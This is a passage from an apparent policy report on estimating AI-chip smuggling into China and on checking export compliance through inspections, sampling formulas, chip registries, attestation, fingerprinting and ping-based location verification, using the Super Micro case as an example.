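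Copying an estimate can also introduce errors. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s, each equal to roughly a third of an H100e. Epoch AI converts its own reading of the CNAS estimate to about 103,000 H100e.

Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, assumes smugglers will take 276,000 chips into China in 2026, or 4% of American chip makers' planned output. This may be a sensible planning assumption, but an auditor should not count it as a fourth independent estimate, because Fist works there too.

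The research firm SemiAnalysis used a different method, tracking where accelerators go after production. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware relayed its estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. SemiAnalysis gave no number of chips, but Tom's Hardware used the chips' rated power to calculate 1.5 million if they are all B200s and 2.1 million if they are all H200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, at 10 kilowatts for eight chips, the number falls to 1.2 million. In H100e the range is 1.2 million to almost 4 million, because a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Most of that range lies above Epoch AI's interval, though smuggling in 2026 may explain part of the difference.

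In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about two million chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's own April report gives 466,000 for those years. China holds about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and two million smuggled chips would account for almost all of that, leaving almost none for legal imports or Chinese-made chips.

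### Estimating from the overlap of two lists

Capture–recapture avoids borrowing a detection rate from another crime. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. With n1 items on one list, n2 on another and m on both, the total is

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose customs records contain 600 AI servers, repair records contain 400, and 120 serial numbers are in both. The auditor can then calculate from the records that customs recorded 30% of the repaired servers (120 of 400), instead of assuming a detection rate. If customs also recorded 30% of the servers missing from the repair records, the total is 600 × 400 / 120 = 2,000. The two lists contain 880 different servers, so the auditor can infer that another 1,120 are on neither.

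The method needs accurate matching and two lists that cover the same stock over the same period. Typing errors make the estimate too high. If clerks mistyped 12 of the 120 shared serial numbers, it would rise to 2,222. Using lists that cover different kinds of buyer would inflate it more. Chinese tenders mostly cover public bodies and loan filings mostly cover companies, so the two lists would share very few items and the estimate would be far too high.

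The lists must also be independent, meaning that appearing on one does not make a server more or less likely to appear on the other. Smuggling breaks this condition. If smugglers bring in 1,000 more servers under false customs descriptions and have them repaired privately, those servers appear on neither list. The lists still contain 600 and 400 servers, with 120 in common, so the estimate stays at 2,000 when the true number is 3,000.

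Partial concealment has a similar effect. Suppose a stock of 2,000 servers is half openly traded and half hidden. Each openly traded server has a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and each hidden one has a 10% chance. Each list will contain about 600 servers, and about 260 will be on both. The formula gives an estimate of 1,385, which misses almost a third of the stock. A third list can help a statistician measure how strongly the lists depend on one another, but not if the same concealment keeps a server off all three.

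The invented operator is an extreme case because all 10,000 accelerators on its declaration are among the 10,800 in suppliers' records. The formula therefore gives 10,800 × 10,000 / 10,000 = 10,800, which is the same as the book balance and misses the 500 unrecorded accelerators.

Epoch AI's evidence shows how hard it would be to apply the method to smuggling as a whole. Its diversion cases total 282,000 H100e and its specific resale cases about 53,000. Most of the resale figure is hardware that the Financial Times reported on sale in China in mid-2025, and Epoch AI can't tell how much of it came from diversions already on its list. The formula gives 282,000 if all of it did, and 1.6 million if none did, since the overlap would then be only about 9,000 H100e. Even that overlap is suspect, because those cases are on both lists only when the same investigation described both ends of the deal.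 Serial numbers from the resale market would establish how much the lists overlap, but dealers have little reason to share them.

### Using an estimate in an audit

Grunewald and Fist offer their figures to help direct attention and money until better data exist, and they are accurate enough for that. BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, while Grunewald and Fist estimate the profits from just three reported smuggling cases at around $140 million. That comparison holds even if the national total is wrong by a factor of three.

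An estimate can also indicate which investigation to finish first. Few single checks could change Epoch AI's estimate as much as tracing Megaspeed's missing chips. The rough version of the calculation counts half of them as smuggled and gives a total of about 610,000 H100e. That total would fall to about 435,000 if a reliable list of serial numbers accounted for every missing chip, and rise to about 790,000 if all of them turned out to have gone to China.

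Auditors can also use estimates to test a declared total, but only for gross understatement. Epoch AI's figures imply that China held about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or between 1.5 and 2.8 million across the 90% interval for smuggling. If China had declared 1.2 million, roughly the sum of its legal imports and domestic production, an auditor would have had good grounds for asking about the rest. China's official total, if read as 16-bit operations, also comes to about 1.9 million. But a declaration of 1.5 million would also have been within the range, so China could have left out 400,000 H100e without failing the test.

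These estimates do not help to show that a particular holder has hidden chips. If smuggled hardware makes up about a third of a country's stock, there are on average 5,000 smuggled chips for every 10,000 legitimate ones, but one data centre may hold only smuggled chips and another may hold none. An auditor who applied the average to the invented operator's 10,000 declared accelerators would estimate 5,000 hidden ones, nearly four times the real 1,300, and would estimate just as many at an honest competitor of the same size. To accuse either company, the auditor needs evidence about that company's own chips, such as a serial number found in the wrong building or a delivery the company cannot explain.

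## Inspecting sites and sampling equipment

The most direct way to get evidence about a company's chips is to visit the company and inspect them. How much a visit can establish depends largely on choices the inspector makes beforehand, above all which list to bring.

### From the document request to the report

In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company first sends its export licence, end-use statement, inventory with serial numbers, rack map, and shipping and receiving logs. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors, and the inspectors check those people's credentials on arrival. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

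The inspector should then choose the units to check at random, from a list the company can no longer change, and reveal the choice only on site. A company that receives the chosen serial numbers a week early needs to put only those units in place.

The inspector counts the servers, finds each sampled unit and compares its serial number with the list. The accelerators' serial numbers are usually inside the server, so the inspector has to open the machine or read them through its management software. Using the software is much faster, but the operator controls it. A sensible compromise is to read every sampled unit's serial number through software and open some of the machines, also checking for tampered labels.

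The next step is to test that the equipment works. Switching a server on is the minimum, but its lights and fans would come on even without accelerators inside. A better test is to run a calculation that only the declared accelerator model can finish in the time allowed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming some serial numbers by attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity that works only while the chip is powered on.

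Finally, the inspector photographs the equipment and reports the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. BIS calls its own visits end-use checks and rates each one favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) explains that "unverified" covers visits where the officer could not get in, find the company or establish what had happened to the goods. Without that rating, an officer who ran out of time might be tempted to pass the site.

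### How many units to check

Suppose a list contains N units, D of them are missing, and the inspector checks n at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n units from N. The inspector finds nothing only if every chosen unit is one of the N − D that are present, and C(N − D, n) of the possible samples are like that. All samples are equally likely, so

chance of finding at least one missing unit = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

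If 100 of 10,000 units are missing, each check has about a 99% chance of finding its unit in place. The chance that 294 checks all find their units in place is just under 5%, which gives the inspector 95% confidence of finding at least one missing unit.

| Units on the list | Missing | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 2,590 |
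| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |

Dividing 3 by the share of chips that is missing gives a good estimate of the number of checks needed. For 1% this is 300 checks, whatever the size of the site. But 1% of a large site is a lot of hardware. An inspector who makes 298 checks at a site with 100,000 chips could easily overlook 100 missing chips. The auditor should therefore first decide how many missing chips would matter, then calculate the sample size from that number.

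If all 294 sampled units are in place, the check would probably have detected a loss of 100 or more across the whole list, but a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. If three of the 294 are missing, the best estimate for the whole list is about 100 missing units, though the true figure could plausibly be from 20 to 300.

The formula also assumes that the inspector draws each chip separately. With eight chips to a server, 294 random chips would be spread over about 265 servers, and opening them all would take a team more than a week at 15 minutes each. Opening 37 servers and checking all 296 chips inside would be faster, and it works if single chips have gone from many different servers. But if the 100 missing chips left as 12 whole servers and half the contents of another, a sample of 37 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of those 13 servers. Whoever removes chips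 for resale will often take the whole server, so the inspector should check that a large number of servers are present and open only some of them.

### Why the list matters more than the sample size

Every figure in the table assumes that the list the inspector samples from includes the missing units. If that list is the hypothetical operator's declaration, no sample can include any of the 1,300 accelerators at the second site.

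The inspector could instead draw the sample from the suppliers' list of 10,800 units. Of these, 800 are at the second site and 100 have gone, so 900 are absent from the declared site. Checking 35 units gives a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the 900, and on average about three of the 35 would be absent. The inspector would therefore learn more from a morning of checks using the suppliers' list than from a month using the declared list, although neither list includes the 500 unrecorded units.

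This works only if the suppliers recorded serial numbers, because an invoice that gives only a quantity does not identify individual units for an inspector to find. The operator may also claim that it returned the missing units to the supplier because they were faulty. The 10,800 already excludes 200 units with documented retirements, so the operator would need new paperwork, which the inspector could ask the supplier to confirm.

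Avellar and Grunewald note that a visit can be worthwhile even without a list if the inspector knows roughly how many chips the company bought. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 10,800 accelerators need about 13.5 megawatts. If the building has a 5-megawatt supply, most of the chips are switched off or somewhere else.

### The Super Micro allegations

The formula also assumes that the inspector can recognise when a unit is missing, which is harder if a lookalike is in its place. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men associated with Super Micro in a case involving this kind of substitution: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun.

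In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The press release does not give a total for what reached China.

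As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made the customer appear to have enough data-centre space.

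For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the customer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say Sun and a broker prepared some of those replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the inspecting officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

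Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial is set for March 2027. Sun's plea makes the general account more credible, but the government still has to prove its case against Liaw and Chang.

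Super Micro is not a defendant. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. But a 2024 board inquiry had also found no evidence of diversion, and the dates in the court records suggest that the alleged scheme was already running by then. The inquiry reviewed 11 export transactions. If 5% of the company's transactions had been part of a scheme, a random sample of 11 would have had only a 43% chance of including one. Even if the sample had included one, the reviewers would have been reading false documents.

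### Checks that would expose a replica

A larger sample helps little when the replicas are good. If an inspector who reads labels recognises a replica only half the time, the number of checks needed for the declared list rises from 294 to about 590. If the replicas always pass, the inspector could read all 10,000 labels and find nothing wrong.

Testing whether a server works is far more useful, and a few tests may be enough. The alleged replicas were physical copies that did not function. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, testing five at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. Servers still in their boxes would need power and cooling for the test, so the inspector should arrange a test bench beforehand. If the customer refuses to let any boxes be opened, the inspector should rate the visit "unverified".

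Testing only whether a server works would not detect a working substitute, such as an older model or a machine borrowed from an affiliate. Attestation could help because a borrowed chip could not be authenticated as the one on the list.

Unannounced inspections also help, though perhaps less than expected. Prosecutors say that Sun and the broker prepared the replicas before the December inspection, which implies that they knew it was coming. An unannounced visit would have left them no time to prepare. But replicas from the August audit already existed, and a company that keeps replicas permanently on display is unlikely to be caught by a surprise visit from an inspector who only reads labels.

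Inspectors can also ask for evidence held by third parties. A landlord can confirm a lease, and a utility can confirm the size of the power supply. Surveillance cameras recorded the alleged preparations in the warehouse, so footage from the days before a visit is worth requesting. The inspector in that case might also have asked why a customer would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on servers that age quickly and then leave them in storage.

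### What happens after the inspector leaves

An inspection can confirm only that the chips were in place on the day of the visit. The operator could ship them all abroad that night, and nobody would notice until the next visit. Temporary absences are even harder to catch. If chips are away for one month of the year, a single visit on a random day has a 1-in-12 chance of catching the absence, and four visits on independent random days have about a 29% chance.

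An operator with several sites could move the same equipment to each one before the inspector arrives. The inspector can detect this by comparing the serial numbers recorded at each site, although a determined operator could change the labels. Visiting all the sites on the same day is a better safeguard, but it requires more inspectors.

Governments have difficulty making unannounced visits abroad. The Inspector General describes BIS staff notifying foreign governments or companies of a pending check and working with US embassies to schedule it. A host government is unlikely to let US officials visit any site they like without notice. BIS could still limit what it discloses, for example by telling the host the week and city in advance but naming the building only on the morning of the visit. Sellers can make unannounced visits a condition of the sale.

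### Cameras, walkthroughs and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compare physical inspection with three ways of checking chips from a distance:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Takes a lot of staff and money |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Synthetic or staged video |
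| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic or staged video |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a chip registry and staff to receive chips |

The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on trials. "High" means that even a well-resourced organisation linked to a state would find the method hard to evade. That rating seems generous for on-site inspection unless inspectors go beyond comparing labels and do the physical tests that Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

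Avellar and Grunewald estimate costs only in general terms, and consider on-site visits expensive enough to reserve for high-risk exports. Remote inspection avoids travel. The company installs fixed cameras, each of which signs its footage with a cryptographic certificate stored in its hardware, so the auditor knows which device the footage came from. Every camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's footage. Nuclear inspectors have cameras designed to reveal tampering, but data centres cannot buy them. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with suitable certificates but could not confirm that it records time and location.

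They worry most that AI could replace the live camera feed with a fake one. Laser scanners around the equipment would help, because a cheat would then have to fool two different kinds of sensor at once. A simpler weakness is that a camera shows only the outside of a rack. If somebody replaces the accelerators inside with scrap of the same size, the footage will reveal the swap only if the camera recorded the work.

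In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows live instructions. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened, or give the employee a code to hold up. Unpredictable requests make prerecorded video useless and artificial video harder to produce. They also let the auditor choose on the spot which serial numbers to check, which a fixed camera doesn't allow. But the employee still handles the equipment, so the auditor cannot feel whether a server is warm or suspiciously light.

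Random return requests bring the chips to the inspector instead. BIS would select serial numbers from a chip registry, a central record of each chip's owner and location, and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. Meeting the short deadline would be evidence that a chip had not been diverted to China, since a chip there would be hard to retrieve in time. A smuggler could still do it, as flights from Shanghai to Singapore take about five hours, but would have to get every requested chip back through customs.

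Avellar and Grunewald think the burden on owners would be small. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. They argue that a return programme would add only a small fraction to this. BIS could also lend a replacement while the owner's chip was away.

Whether that is enough depends on how much diversion BIS wants to detect. At a site with 10,000 chips, about 45 are normally replaced each year. If BIS requested another 45, doubling the number of swaps, it would have a 90% chance of detecting that 500 chips were missing, but only a 36% chance if 100 were missing. For a 95% chance of detecting 100 missing chips, it would need to request 294, more than six times the normal replacements. Small programmes are therefore much better at catching customers who have diverted most of their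 chips. If half the chips were missing, ten requests would almost certainly reveal it.

Newer hardware may also be less convenient to return. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, two accelerators share a board with an ordinary processor, so a request for one chip could mean removing all three. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

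### How many checks BIS can do

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. These checks cover every kind of product that BIS controls, and the report gives no separate figure for AI chips.

BIS's export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to the count its head gave Congress (Axios, 2025). That works out to about 135 checks per officer a year, or more than one every two working days, including travel. At that pace, officers cannot look for 294 serial numbers at each site, let alone open the servers.

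The Inspector General found that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported each year, and found weaknesses in how staff choose what to check. Staff searched millions of shipping records by hand, one going back 12 months and another five years, and none carried out a formal risk assessment. Of 676 checks relating mainly to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 financial years, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS chooses checks by suspicion rather than at random. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but the results cannot show how common violations are. Adding a small random sample each year would give BIS a baseline.

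The records were also poor. The Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that in 111 cases the official file lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit. Staff later produced more documents for 79 of them, but for seven they could not find even the officer's trip report. Companies rated "unverified" were supposed to go on an internal watch list within days, but one took 706 days to be added and 15 were never added. These checks were not about AI chips in Asia, and BIS may have improved since 2023. But an audit in 2020 had criticised the same lack of a consistent selection method, and the guides BIS wrote in response only explained how to enter data.

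Torres (2026), in the Mondaq article *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, reports that the administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, up from the $235 million enacted for 2026. She adds that the request would fund 1,077 positions, including nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. GAO found that in the 2024 financial year BIS had 585 funded positions and no long-term workforce plan. Congress may not provide the full amount, since for 2026 it enacted nearly $70 million less than the $303 million the administration requested.

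Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that fines would cover the cost of new agents (Roll Call, 2026). BIS says it imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, more than its 2026 budget. But $95 million of that came from a single case about chip-design software, so the income could vary a lot from year to year.

Forty more officers working at the same rate could roughly quadruple the number of checks, but more than 95% of exported items would still go unchecked. Coverage of AI chips could be much higher, because one large data centre may hold tens of thousands of them. The larger difficulty is that an inspection thorough enough to expose replicas takes far longer than an officer now has.

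### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Because of this shortage, Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors, who would inspect sites and report in a standard format. No such system exists yet. Private firms could hire technical staff faster than a government agency, and the industry would bear the cost. Private auditors might also gain access to sites more easily, since a customer can agree to admit them in a sales contract, without negotiation between governments.

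An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason not to upset it. If companies choose their own auditors, strict auditors will lose business. In the Super Micro case, a sales manager allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor to examine one of his own best customers. Leaving inspections entirely to the exporter, another option Avellar and Grunewald list, has the same problem because the exporter profits from the next sale.

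Some private auditors do resign over concerns about a client. The accounting firm EY resigned in the middle of its audit of Super Micro in 2024, although a board inquiry that ended later that year found no misconduct. Government inspectors are not always impartial either. Staff of the International Trade Administration, whose job is to promote American exports, checked firearms shipments for BIS, and GAO found that BIS had no reasonable assurance that they were qualified or impartial.

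Who pays matters less if the company cannot choose the auditor. Exporters could pay into a common fund, and BIS could assign an auditor to each site, change the assignment every year or two and receive the report before the company sees it. BIS officers should also repeat some of the inspections without telling the auditor which ones. If an auditor inspects 200 sites and falsifies the reports for 20 of them, the same sampling formula gives BIS an 89% chance of picking at least one of those sites when it revisits 20 at random. The revisits would take one officer about two months at the present pace, although proper inspections would take longer. They also have to follow soon after the audits, or the company can say that the chips left the site in between.

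Accrediting auditors would not fix gaps in the sampling list. If BIS gives an honest, well-trained auditor only the operator's own inventory, the auditor will miss the same 1,300 chips as any other auditor. To prevent this, BIS would have to collect serial numbers from manufacturers and server builders and pass them to the auditors, which its current rules do not provide for.

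## Tagging chips and verifying their location

A list of manufacturers' serial numbers helps an auditor only if each number stays with its chip. Gigabyte traced the rack in Shanghai from a serial number alone, but the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case had serial-number stickers too. Several other identifiers are harder to copy or move, and one of them lets an auditor check roughly where a chip is without visiting it.

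### Labels, seals, trackers and keys

A printed serial number doesn't reliably identify a chip, because, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, a cheater can move the identifier from one chip to another. Nvidia's management software also reads a serial number stored on the accelerator's circuit board. This number is harder to forge, but it stays with the old board if a workshop moves the processor to a new one.

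A tamper-evident seal is a numbered tag or sticker that breaks visibly when somebody opens what it closes. On a server's lid, an intact seal would show that nobody had removed the accelerators, so an inspector could check a hundred servers in the time it takes to open a few. This works only if the inspector saw genuine chips inside before sealing the lid, and if somebody trustworthy replaces the seal after each repair. A site with 10,000 accelerators normally replaces about 45 a year, which would mean breaking up to 45 of its 1,250 seals, not counting other repairs. Seals are also an old way of protecting shipments. Companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this practice expensive and prone to abuse.

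US authorities have secretly placed trackers in advanced chip shipments that they consider likely to be diverted, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Garattoni, in *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*, adds that officials hid some trackers in the packaging and others inside the servers. A smuggler who repacks the servers leaves behind any tracker in the packaging. As with BIS's end-use checks, officials choose shipments they already suspect, so the results can't show how common diversion is.

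Attestation ties an identity to the chip itself. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. An auditor sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the auditor checks the signature with the public key. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply would fail the check.

A valid signature proves that something holding the key is switched on and reachable, but not that the chip is in the server being inspected. That server could forward the inspector's random number to a chip in another building for signing. Disconnecting the server from every network before the test would rule this out.

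The key may also be vulnerable. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia's security system for these keys is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. An attacker with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might extract the key and load it into a decoy, which could then respond to location checks in place of a chip that had left the country. A small reseller probably couldn't do this, but a state could afford the equipment.

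| Identifier | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The label | Anyone can copy or move it |
| Stored serial number | The circuit board | Stays behind if the processor moves to another board |
| Tamper-evident seal | A closed crate, lid or rack door | Repairs break it |
| Hidden tracker | The packaging or the server | A smuggler can find it or leave it behind |
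| Secret key | The chip | A well-equipped attacker may extract it |
| Manufacturing fingerprint | The chip | Nobody has shown that it works for large numbers of chips |

### Fingerprints from 24 chips

A chip's fingerprint is a pattern in its behaviour that comes from tiny manufacturing differences, so nothing has to be added to the chip to create it. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could use small speed differences between the parts of a graphics processor to tell apart devices with identical hardware and software.

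Tee and Happel developed a version of chip fingerprinting for AI accelerators. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they succeed. This order serves as a fingerprint because it differs between chips but is similar each time the same chip runs the program. The auditor also supplies a number, called a seed, that changes the fingerprint. Without the seed, a cheat could record one fingerprint, move the chip and keep sending the recording.

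The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs to register the chip and the other two to identify it. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, the accuracy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

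The result is promising, but the test was very small. At 98.5% accuracy, an auditor checking 10,000 chips would misidentify 150 of them, and similar fingerprints are more likely to occur among 10,000 chips than among 24. Confirming that a chip is the one claimed should be easier than picking it out of thousands, but Tee and Happel did not report an error rate for that task. They say further research is needed to establish whether the fingerprints stay stable after transport, after the power goes off and on, and across a range of temperatures.

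The program's slowness also makes it hard for the auditor to judge distance from the reply time. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal takes about 38 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shanghai and back through optical fibre. Someone who made the program run 1.3% faster could therefore completely hide a move between the two cities. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and mention overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) as one way to gain time.

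Registration could be slow too. A daily check over five years, with a new seed each time, would need 1,825 seeds. If the manufacturer recorded eight runs for each seed, as in the test, it would have to run the program for nearly 12 hours on every chip before selling it. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours.

### What a chip registry could cover

Public keys and fingerprints are useful only if the auditor knows which chip they belong to and who should have it. A chip registry would record this. A good entry would list the chip's serial number, public key, model, maker, every owner so far, approved site, and whether it is in use, in storage, under repair or destroyed. BIS has no such registry. Avellar and Grunewald want it to create one that covers American exports and re-exports from other countries, but they acknowledge that some foreign governments and resellers may not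 cooperate.

The maker can create the entry before the first sale, but keeping it accurate after a resale is harder. One solution would be to hold the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms its arrival. A seller that failed to report the sale would then have to account for a chip it no longer had. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

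A registry would list the invented operator's 800 recorded accelerators at the undeclared site under the operator's name, so an auditor would easily see that the declaration omitted them. If a participating maker had registered the 500 that arrived through an untracked channel, the registry would list those under an earlier buyer's name. That buyer would have to produce chips it no longer had. The auditor could question that buyer first, but would still not know who held the chips.

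None of this works for chips missing from the registry. Makers sold roughly the first 20 million H100e worldwide without one. They could add those chips from their sales records, but they would often know only the first buyer. They could also ask owners to register older chips before getting repairs or software updates. Honest owners would mostly comply, but smugglers would avoid registering by going to independent repair shops.

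A larger gap is chips from makers outside the scheme, such as Huawei, which is unlikely to give the US government its customer list. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips account for about half the computing power located in China, so even a perfect registry of American chips would miss that half. A treaty could bring in Chinese makers, which an export-control programme cannot do.

### Timing a chip's reply

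Attestation can also limit where a chip could be. The method is called delay-based or ping-based location verification:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
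4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The formula is

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a 10-millisecond round trip over fibre puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. But a cheat might use a radio link for most of the route, and radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, which raises the bound to 1,500 km. A cautious auditor should use this looser bound, because no signal can travel faster than light. The round-trip time also includes any time the chip spends signing the number, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

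Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a customer in Singapore and the auditor wants to rule out that it is in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. If a landmark server in Singapore queried a chip in Shanghai, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds through fibre, and at least 25 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Round-trip time to Singapore | Greatest distance in fibre | Greatest distance at light speed | Could the chip be in Shanghai? |
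|---|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 60 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 9,000 km | Yes |

The chip that took 60 milliseconds to reply might still be in Singapore, behind a congested network. An operator can also slow a reply deliberately, so the test can confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. With several servers, the auditor can use each reply time to draw a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

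El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which relays a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares chip location verification to Apple's Find My feature. The comparison somewhat overstates its accuracy. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that set out the method in detail, acknowledges that it is much less precise than GPS but considers it harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

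The low precision matters most near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, a distance light can travel and return in about a millisecond, so a landmark server in Hanoi would have to receive a chip's reply within that time to rule out that the chip is in China. This is one reason Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers close to high-risk destinations.

The method's low precision also limits its use in a stock audit. If the operator's undeclared site is across town from its declared one, chips at both sites will respond in almost the same time. Timing would be precise enough for an exporter checking that the chips were still in Malaysia, but not for an inspector checking which building they were in.

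### Silent chips, trusted servers

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is powered on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives little information between export and installation, so it would miss a diversion in transit. It also would not have shown what was in the boxes that Nvidia's staff saw at Megaspeed.

A chip that doesn't respond may therefore be in a warehouse, under repair, behind a broken network connection, in a secure data centre with no internet access, or smuggled to China. The auditor needs a rule for these cases, such as allowing 30 days for a response and then asking the owner, identified through a registry, to show the chip to an inspector. In the invented example, any of the 800 recorded chips at the undeclared site that responded would be shown to be running somewhere, and the operator would have to account for the rest after the deadline.

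Avellar and Grunewald describe how operators can also distort the timing, either by sending replies along a roundabout route to disguise a chip's location or by using private high-speed lines to make it appear to be somewhere else. The high-speed lines are a problem mainly for a verifier who infers distance from typical internet delays. If the verifier instead uses the speed of light to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance, a faster line cannot make the chip look closer than it is.

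The bound is valid only if the server and the key are trustworthy. Someone who controls a landmark server can falsify the response times it reports, and someone who has extracted a chip's key can use it in a decoy placed near the server. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as a chip maker checking on its own customers.

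They conclude that a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible approach, but they also think the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic and rate its effectiveness as high, the same rating they give on-site inspection. Their rating seems too high for chips in storage, which the method cannot locate, but it is reasonable for a data centre that normally keeps its chips running.

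### How much testing it has had

Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, as do Avellar and Grunewald, but neither source gives an error rate. The demonstration shows that existing chips can answer signed pings, but not how often an honest customer's chips would fail the test or how often diverted chips would pass.

Measurements of real cloud computers come closer to a field test. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes checking a cloud provider's stated location for a GPU by timing signals between the GPU and a set of internet probes. Because no signal travels faster than light, each round-trip time places the GPU within a circle around that probe, and any stated location outside the area where the circles overlap is false. Of the 169 probes that responded, one returned a time that was physically impossible for its registered location,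 because the registration was wrong. The researchers used a statistical fit that discarded it.

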